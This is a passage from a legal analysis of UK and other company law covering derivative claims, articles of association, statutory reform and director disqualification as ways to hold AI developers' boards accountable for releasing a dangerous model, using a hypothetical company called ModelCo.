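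The charity must still find out that it happened, and would probably need a whistleblower to do so. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the 12 companies at 10% or less on protecting employees who speak up. The person who lied must also be a director. If the head of safety hid the results but is not on the board, the charity cannot bring a derivative claim over her deception and could only sue directors who failed to supervise her. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* advises boards to set up clear reporting lines and procedures for escalating AI risks, so a board that had none might be in breach of section 174.

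It is also possible that nobody lied, but an AI system left the failed test out of its summary of the board papers and none of the directors read the original. In *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Australian case that Petrin discusses, the judge warned against using AI summaries as a substitute for reading board papers carefully. English courts do not have to follow the case, but they would probably agree. If nobody lied, the claim would be about carelessness, which is harder to win.

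With good evidence of deliberate deception, this version of the claim is the most likely to get permission. But it could become unnecessary once the other directors learn the truth, because they can then withdraw the model, dismiss the chief executive and have the company sue him. The charity would need the court mainly if they refused to act, and a judge would then want to know their reasons for refusing.

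### If a large investor sues

Suppose a pension fund with a 4% stake in ModelCo, worth £1.6 billion, brings the original claim instead of the charity. The fund clearly has a real interest in the company's success. It can afford experts and an adverse costs order, and other institutions may take its views seriously.

But the fund's financial interest could also call its motive into question. If a disaster would cost the fund far more on its other investments than on its ModelCo shares, ModelCo could argue that the fund is really suing to protect those investments. This objection seems much weaker than the one against the charity, since the fund would still lose £1.6 billion if ModelCo failed.

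The fund might get past the first stage, where the company's evidence does not yet count and where Trower treated ClientEarth's motive as a serious problem. It would probably still lose at the full hearing, because the directors knew about the risk, discussed it and accepted it. A large investor makes the biggest difference when combined with one of the other variations. For example, a pension fund with documents showing that the chief executive lied would have a strong application.

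Instead of bringing a derivative claim, the shareholder could threaten to vote against the directors. If it had bought its shares when ModelCo listed, it might also have a claim of its own over false statements about safety. Ahern points out that section 90 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which covers misleading listing particulars, may be a more direct route than directors' duties.

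### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the obvious British company to compare with ModelCo, but its shares are not publicly traded. Google bought DeepMind Technologies, a private English company, in 2014, and the business now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. An outside shareholder of Alphabet would therefore need to bring a double derivative claim.

The common-law rules for such a claim do not cover an honest but reckless release. Even if a director of the subsidiary had lied about test results, the claimant would probably have to show that the wrongdoers also controlled Alphabet, because Alphabet could otherwise replace that director.

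She might not even know whom to sue. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils responsible for safety decisions, but the September 2025 version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". If Google executives in California decide when to release a model, the directors of the English company may have done nothing wrong.

Her better option would be to sue Alphabet's directors in the United States, probably by bringing an oversight claim in Delaware, where Alphabet was incorporated. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI. Petrin thinks the ice cream case, *Marchand*, may make such claims easier when AI is central to the company's business. AI is increasingly central to Alphabet's business, but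 a board with a framework, a testing programme and regular reports would look very different from Blue Bell's board.

American shareholders have begun to bring derivative suits involving AI. The D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (2026) lists these suits among newer kinds of AI litigation, alongside claims that companies overstated their AI prospects, understated the risks or misrepresented their spending. Those other claims are about what a company told its investors, which is much easier to litigate than whether a model might cause a disaster.

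### Mistral AI

Mistral AI is also private. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund led the investment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Its other backers include American, Asian and Gulf investors (Boero, 2026, *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*).

If Mistral is still an SAS, the unlisted type of company it began as, a charity would struggle to get a share. A former employee with a few shares would be a more realistic claimant, and she could sue without a court's permission.

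But she could ask only for damages payable to the company. If Mistral released a dangerous model and nothing had yet gone wrong, there would be no loss to claim. French law would not let her use this procedure to stop the release. An order after the release would achieve little, because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models.

The AI Act applies directly to Mistral, and a fine would give the shareholder a loss to recover. Since the AI Act is not company law, she would probably have to argue that the managers who caused the breach had mismanaged the business. This version of the claim is the most likely to work in France, but she could bring it only after the company had been fined.

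### Whether directors' personal fault will still matter

All of these claims depend on finding a director who did something wrong. Petrin thinks this may become a less useful way to hold companies to account, because as AI systems act more independently, they may cause harm that no particular person intended, foresaw or could have prevented. Under British law, even victims who sue the company face this problem, because its liability usually depends on a wrong by someone who acted for it. Petrin would prefer companies to owe their own duty to use AI safely, whether or not any individual was at fault. Managers would then be responsible mainly for having good systems and controls, and much less for their personal part in particular decisions.

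Making a company pay for accidents that were nobody's fault would help victims but leave less room for derivative claims. The company would have a large loss and no director to recover it from. Shareholders could sue only over the board's systems for monitoring risk, as in a Delaware oversight claim.

Petrin's argument is persuasive for accidents that emerge from thousands of small technical choices, but less so for ModelCo, where a handful of people voted to skip a safety check and the company recorded their decision. Identifiable people will probably continue to decide whether to release a frontier model, at least for as long as boards insist on making that decision. Petrin accepts that individual judgment is still central to directors' duties.

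### The case for leaving it to regulators

Many people would say that shareholders are the wrong people to police catastrophic risk. A regulator can act for everyone a disaster might hurt, without showing that the disaster would lower the share price. It can employ specialists, and apply the same rules to every developer so that careful ones do not lose out. It can also get information that shareholders cannot. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls under the AI Act, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview.

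Lawsuits over voluntary frameworks may also make the frameworks worse, because lawyers would remove commitments if breaking one could get every director sued. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. Vague, flexible wording may suit learning, but it is a poor basis for accountability.

This argument seems right about the original ModelCo case. A board that knowingly takes a lawful risk with other people's lives is a problem for public law, and a court that can consider only whether the risk was good for shareholders is badly placed to stop it. The argument's weakness is that regulators can be slow, underfunded or absent, and companies do not reliably keep promises that nobody enforces. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies had been inconsistent in keeping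 their earlier voluntary commitments.

Shareholder claims are more useful when someone inside the company has lied. Regulators depend heavily on what developers report. If ModelCo's chief executive gave the AI Office the same false results he gave the board, it would know no more than the directors did. A shareholder with a whistleblower's documents could then be the first outsider to learn the truth. She could start a derivative claim, but sending the documents to the regulator would be faster and cost her almost nothing.

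## How a catastrophic-risk duty could be made enforceable

ModelCo's board, which released a dangerous model before outside testers had finished, would probably win in court because section 172 lets directors weigh safety against revenue. Shareholders could take that choice away by writing a safety rule into the company's articles of association. Because *Companies Act 2006, Section 171* (2006) requires directors to follow the articles, directors who broke the rule would breach their duty whatever they honestly believed.

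### A vague clause and a precise one

ModelCo's shareholders might adopt either of these clauses:

- "The company shall develop artificial intelligence safely and for the benefit of humanity."
- "Before supplying a model to anyone, the company shall test whether it could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. If it could, the company shall not supply it until [a named tester] has confirmed in writing that the safeguards work."

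Real companies have clauses like the first. United Utilities (2024) adopted articles for its water company that define the company's purpose as benefiting its members while delivering "long term value for customers, communities and the environment, taken as a whole". The phrase "taken as a whole" makes a breach very hard to prove, because a company that pollutes a river can argue that its customers' low bills make up for the harm.

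The vague clause would leave a judge with much the same problem as ClientEarth's claim did. Experts would disagree about what "safely" means, and the judge would probably accept any answer a reasonable board could give. If the court ordered the directors to develop AI "safely", they would not know what they had to do. The clause might also give ModelCo a purpose beyond its members' benefit under section 172(2), but the directors would still decide in good faith how to pursue it.

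Under the precise clause, the judge only has to decide whether ModelCo's test showed the danger and whether the tester's written confirmation exists. Neither question requires an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and ModelCo published the answers to both. A shareholder who heard about the release in time could also try to prevent it. Section 178, reproduced in Company Law Club's *Directors' duties*, gives a threatened breach the same consequences as the older law did, including an injunction.

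The precise clause has two gaps: it doesn't cover a model that could shut down a power grid, and the board could choose an easy test. Gelter describes the same trade-off in rules about who may sue. A fixed rule is cheap and predictable to apply, but it stops some good cases and lets through some bad ones. ModelCo could at least close the second gap by letting the named tester choose the test.

A shareholder suing on ModelCo's behalf would still need the court's permission, and the judge would ask whether a director following section 172 would sue over a release that had made the company £300 million. The claimant's motive and the costs would also remain obstacles. Other shareholders might try to ratify the breach by a simple majority. The claimant could reply, citing the reasoning in *Edwards v Halliwell*, that a simple majority cannot excuse an act that requires a larger majority.

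### Changing the rule

Shareholders can amend the articles by special resolution, according to ACCA, a professional body for accountants. This takes 75% of the votes cast. ModelCo's board could therefore ask shareholders to delete the clause, but it would have to call a meeting and explain why. A board can change an ordinary safety framework quickly and without a shareholder vote.

Entrenchment makes the clause harder to remove. *Companies Act 2006, Section 22* (2006) lets the articles set stricter conditions than a special resolution, such as a 90% vote. Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association* gives an outsider's consent as another example. An existing company can entrench a clause by special resolution. Part of section 22 would instead require every member's agreement, which no large listed company could get, but that part is not in force. The private equity industry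 body BVCA (2012) warned that bringing it into force could lead to expensive litigation.

Members can change even an entrenched clause if they all agree. Unanimous agreement is practically impossible in a listed company, so if the named tester went out of business, ModelCo might be unable to release anything. The clause should therefore specify who picks a replacement. Entrenchment gives no protection against a sole shareholder. For example, if Google DeepMind's English company adopted the clause, its parent could delete it whenever it liked.

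Shareholders may also be unwilling to vote for the clause. The early release left ModelCo's shareholders £260 million better off on average, so an investor who cared only about money would oppose a clause forbidding it. Founders who want the clause should probably adopt it before selling shares to outsiders.

Shareholders who want to stop a release may not need to amend their company's articles, because many companies' articles, including those of United Utilities, already let members give the board binding instructions by special resolution. According to the government's notes on *Section 171*, a company's constitution includes decisions taken under its articles, so a board that ignored such an instruction would breach that section.

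### When a member can sue in her own right

Section 33 also makes the articles a contract between the company and its members, according to ACCA. A member who sues on that contract is enforcing her own right, so she needs no permission and the judge does not examine her motives. But courts have usually confined these claims to rights she holds as a member, such as the right to vote. They tend to treat a breach of the rules for running the business as a wrong to the company.

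The most helpful case for a claimant is *Quin & Axtens v Salmon* (1909). The company's articles stopped the board from buying or letting certain premises if either of two managing directors objected. Salmon, who was one of the two and also a shareholder, objected. A simple majority of the shareholders tried to approve the deals anyway, but Salmon won an injunction because the majority could not override the articles without amending them. ModelCo's precise clause similarly makes a decision depend on someone's consent.

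Lawyers still disagree about how far *Salmon* extends. ModelCo could strengthen a member's position by adding that each member has a personal right to enforce the clause. A member who sued would still face the loser-pays rule, with no prospect of a costs indemnity.

### A new duty in statute

Parliament could instead change the duties of every director. The best-known British proposal is the Better Business Act (2021), a draft bill from B Lab UK, which promotes the certified businesses known as B Corps. The bill would rewrite section 172 so that a company's purpose was to benefit its members while also benefiting society and the environment, and the company would have to reduce the harm it does to either, with the goal of eliminating it. B Lab UK says more than 3,000 businesses and organisations support its campaign (Better Business Act).

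This would remove one of the largest hurdles in the ModelCo claim. The directors could no longer defend risking other people's lives by saying that it was good for the members. The permission test would change too, because it depends on what a director following section 172 would do, and that director would now have to take harm to the public seriously. A charity trying to prevent such harm would also look less like a claimant with an ulterior motive.

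However, the draft keeps the test of what "the director considers, in good faith" to be best, and directors would owe the duty "solely to the company". The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that it creates no new right for anyone except members to hold directors to account. The campaign intended this, and denies trying to impose new liabilities on directors in *Empowering directors to deliver a cleaner greener fairer recovery for all*, on the Institute of Directors' website. The people a disaster might kill could not sue, and most of the shareholders who could would have little reason to. Delaware's public benefit corporations have the same gap, since section 367 lets only stockholders with a large enough stake enforce directors' duties.

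The High Pay Centre's *Company Directors (Duties) Bill* (2025) noted that no director of Carillion, a failed construction company, or of Thames Water had been held to account under section 172 for disregarding workers and customers. It supported a bill from the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley that would have put employees and the environment on the same footing as shareholders, but called for "wider society" to be added. That addition matters here because most victims of an AI disaster would be neither employees nor shareholders. The paper also called for the audit regulator to be able to investigate directors, fine them or remove them from the register of directors.

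The government declined to support Wrigley's bill. According to Board Agenda's *Minister pours cold water on bid to reform directors duties* (2025), the minister Justin Madders said section 172 already required directors to consider employees, the community and the environment. ISS's *UK Private Member's Bill Challenges Traditional Shareholder Primacy* (2025) reports that the Commons adjourned the debate on 4 July 2025. UK Parliament's *Company Directors (Duties) Bill* (2025) shows that the bill had not become law by 30 April 2026, and private members' bills that have not passed lapse at the end of a parliamentary session.

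In January 2026 the government also dropped the audit reform bill that the High Pay Centre had hoped would create an enforcer. Better Business Act's *Corporate governance reform isn’t optional, it’s how business builds resilience* (2026) reports that ministers cited the burden on business, economic growth and a lack of parliamentary time.

Even if nobody enforced the duty, lawyers would advise boards about it, and a director who wanted to delay a release could cite it to her colleagues. This would help cautious boards more than it would restrain reckless ones. A duty owed to several groups can also make directors less accountable, as the AkzoNobel case suggests.

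Sales suggests that claimants could prove breaches more easily if Parliament set clearer objective standards. For example, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the company's technology from causing mass deaths would make the directors' honest belief irrelevant. A ban on releasing a model before it passes a specified test would also avoid most of the dispute over what counts as reasonable.

### Making lawsuits cheaper

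Other reforms would leave directors' duties unchanged but make them easier to enforce. In 2022 Gelter proposed that, in countries with the loser-pays rule, a claimant should risk only the costs of the preliminary stage. Once a court admits her claim, the company should normally pay, even if she loses. Gelter also proposed that a judge approve her lawyers' fees at the end, taking account of what they had won for the company.

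Gelter's second proposal is that British judges should ask at the preliminary stage whether the directors have a conflict of interest that makes them unlikely to sue. At present, judges consider whether the claim is strong and whether pursuing it would be good for the company. Judges can assess independence more easily than business decisions, and a shareholder rarely has much evidence about the merits so early. Gelter reports John Armour's suggestion that British judges could move towards this approach by reinterpreting the existing test.

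Israel offers some support for the costs proposal. Once a court there approves a derivative claim, the company must cover the claimant's fees, and the securities regulator can help fund public-interest claims against listed companies. Gelter cites a study that found 108 derivative suits, most of them brought after a specialised business court opened in Tel Aviv in 2010. The new court may explain much of the increase.

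The conflict test is harder to apply to ModelCo because the charity is suing every director. If being a defendant is enough to create a conflict, any claimant can pass the test by suing the whole board. Delaware courts avoid this by asking whether each director faces a substantial likelihood of liability, but the judge then has to consider the merits. If being a defendant were enough, the charity would reach disclosure and could read the board minutes, but it would still have to prove a breach at trial.

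Because ClientEarth lost at the preliminary stage, Gelter's costs proposal would not have helped it, but a costs cap would have. Britain already caps costs in many environmental judicial reviews, in which courts check whether public bodies have acted lawfully, because the Aarhus Convention requires that these challenges not be prohibitively expensive. Rules introduced in 2013 set a default limit on what a losing claimant pays the other side, at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. A winning claimant can recover up to £35,000. Judges have since gained the power to vary these limits.

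A claimant protected by a cap would still have to pay her own lawyers. Suppose a failed application costs her £500,000, half of it for the company's lawyers. A £5,000 cap would reduce her bill to £255,000, which is still too much for most people. A cap would be more useful to a charity with lawyers on its staff. The £35,000 limit could also leave a winning claimant out of pocket if she had used expensive experts.

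The company's shareholders would have to pay the other £245,000, even if they had opposed the lawsuit. This is harder to justify than asking taxpayers to help keep the government within the law. But £245,000 is less than 0.001% of ModelCo's value, and with a cap, claimants would know how much they were risking before they sued.

### The danger of abuse

The main objection to making derivative claims easier to bring is that it would encourage bad ones. Gelter accepts that lawyers may sue to obtain a settlement that pays them well and does little for the company, and he cites American research that found derivative suits reduced shareholders' wealth. An AI company's competitor could also quietly fund a shareholder's lawsuit to delay a new model. Even a hopeless case might achieve this if the judge could not consider the merits early on.

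Keay thinks people exaggerate the risk of a flood of claims. Canada and Singapore let judges accept an application from any "proper person", and neither has had such a flood. But both countries still require the court's permission, so their experience is better evidence for letting more people apply than for weakening the test for permission. Keay would also require a judge's approval before anyone settled or dropped a derivative claim, as New Zealand does. This would make it harder for directors to buy off the claimant. English judges can already impose this condition but do not have to.

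The Companies Act contains a narrower model for reform. Directors who make political donations without the shareholders' authority are liable to the company, and a group of members can sue them in its name. Gelter notes that the group normally needs 5% of the capital, but under section 370 any 50 members also qualify. The group does not need the court's permission to sue, although a director can ask the court to stop the claim on limited grounds. Once the group has sued, it can demand the company's information about the matter. Parliament could create a similar claim for breaches of a specific AI safety rule. A campaign or a determined competitor could find 50 shareholders fairly easily, so the rule would need to be clear enough for a judge to dismiss bad claims quickly.

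### A guardian with one share

A company can also choose who enforces the duty. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has articles that make the Secretary of State a "Special Member" with the power to appoint a "Special Director" (Network Rail, 2019). ModelCo could similarly issue one special share to an independent safety institute.

The institute would be a member, so it could bring a derivative claim without any change in the law. If the safety clause was entrenched, the members could not remove it by unanimous agreement unless the institute consented. The arrangement would work even in a subsidiary whose parent owned every other share. A court would also find it harder to question the institute's motive for enforcing the clause, since the company had given it that job.

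If the institute could appoint a director, that director would see the kind of board papers that ClientEarth could not get. The director would owe ModelCo the same duties as the rest of the board, including confidentiality, so the articles would need to allow the director to report safety problems to the institute. ModelCo should also give the institute money for lawsuits in advance, because otherwise the board could cut its funding when the institute objected to something.

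Such a guardian could become too friendly with management, or hold up a useful product for bad reasons. The bigger weakness is that the arrangement is voluntary, and the companies most willing to appoint a guardian are probably the ones that need one least.

### Disqualification and public enforcement

A public body can act against companies that would never volunteer for supervision. The British state already does this, for example by disqualifying directors, which is a possible consequence of breaching their duties (EM Law, 2024). Bans can last up to 15 years, and a director can accept one without a trial. The Secretary of State can seek a ban in the public interest even if the company is solvent.

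Most bans follow an insolvency. The Insolvency Service obtains roughly a thousand a year, mainly against directors of small companies, and many recent cases involved abuse of Covid support loans. Bans on directors of large listed companies are rare.

Carillion is the best-known recent exception. It collapsed in January 2018, and the government began disqualification proceedings against eight former directors three years later. In 2023 three former executives accepted bans of 8 to 12½ years over misleading financial information. The government dropped its case against the other five, all non-executives, shortly before trial. The High Pay Centre is right that nobody was held to account under section 172, but public enforcement did reach the people who had run the company, although it took more than five years and did not prevent the collapse.

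Competition law has a form of director disqualification that would suit AI safety better. The Competition and Markets Authority can ask a court to disqualify a director whose company has broken competition law, if the director's conduct makes them unfit. The company need not be insolvent, and the court can ban a director who did not know about the breach but should have. Parliament could give an AI regulator the same power, which would let it pursue ModelCo's directors without waiting for a disaster or a shareholder willing to sue. The regulator would need a clear safety law to enforce and the power to stop a release, because a ban on the directors would come too late to prevent the harm.
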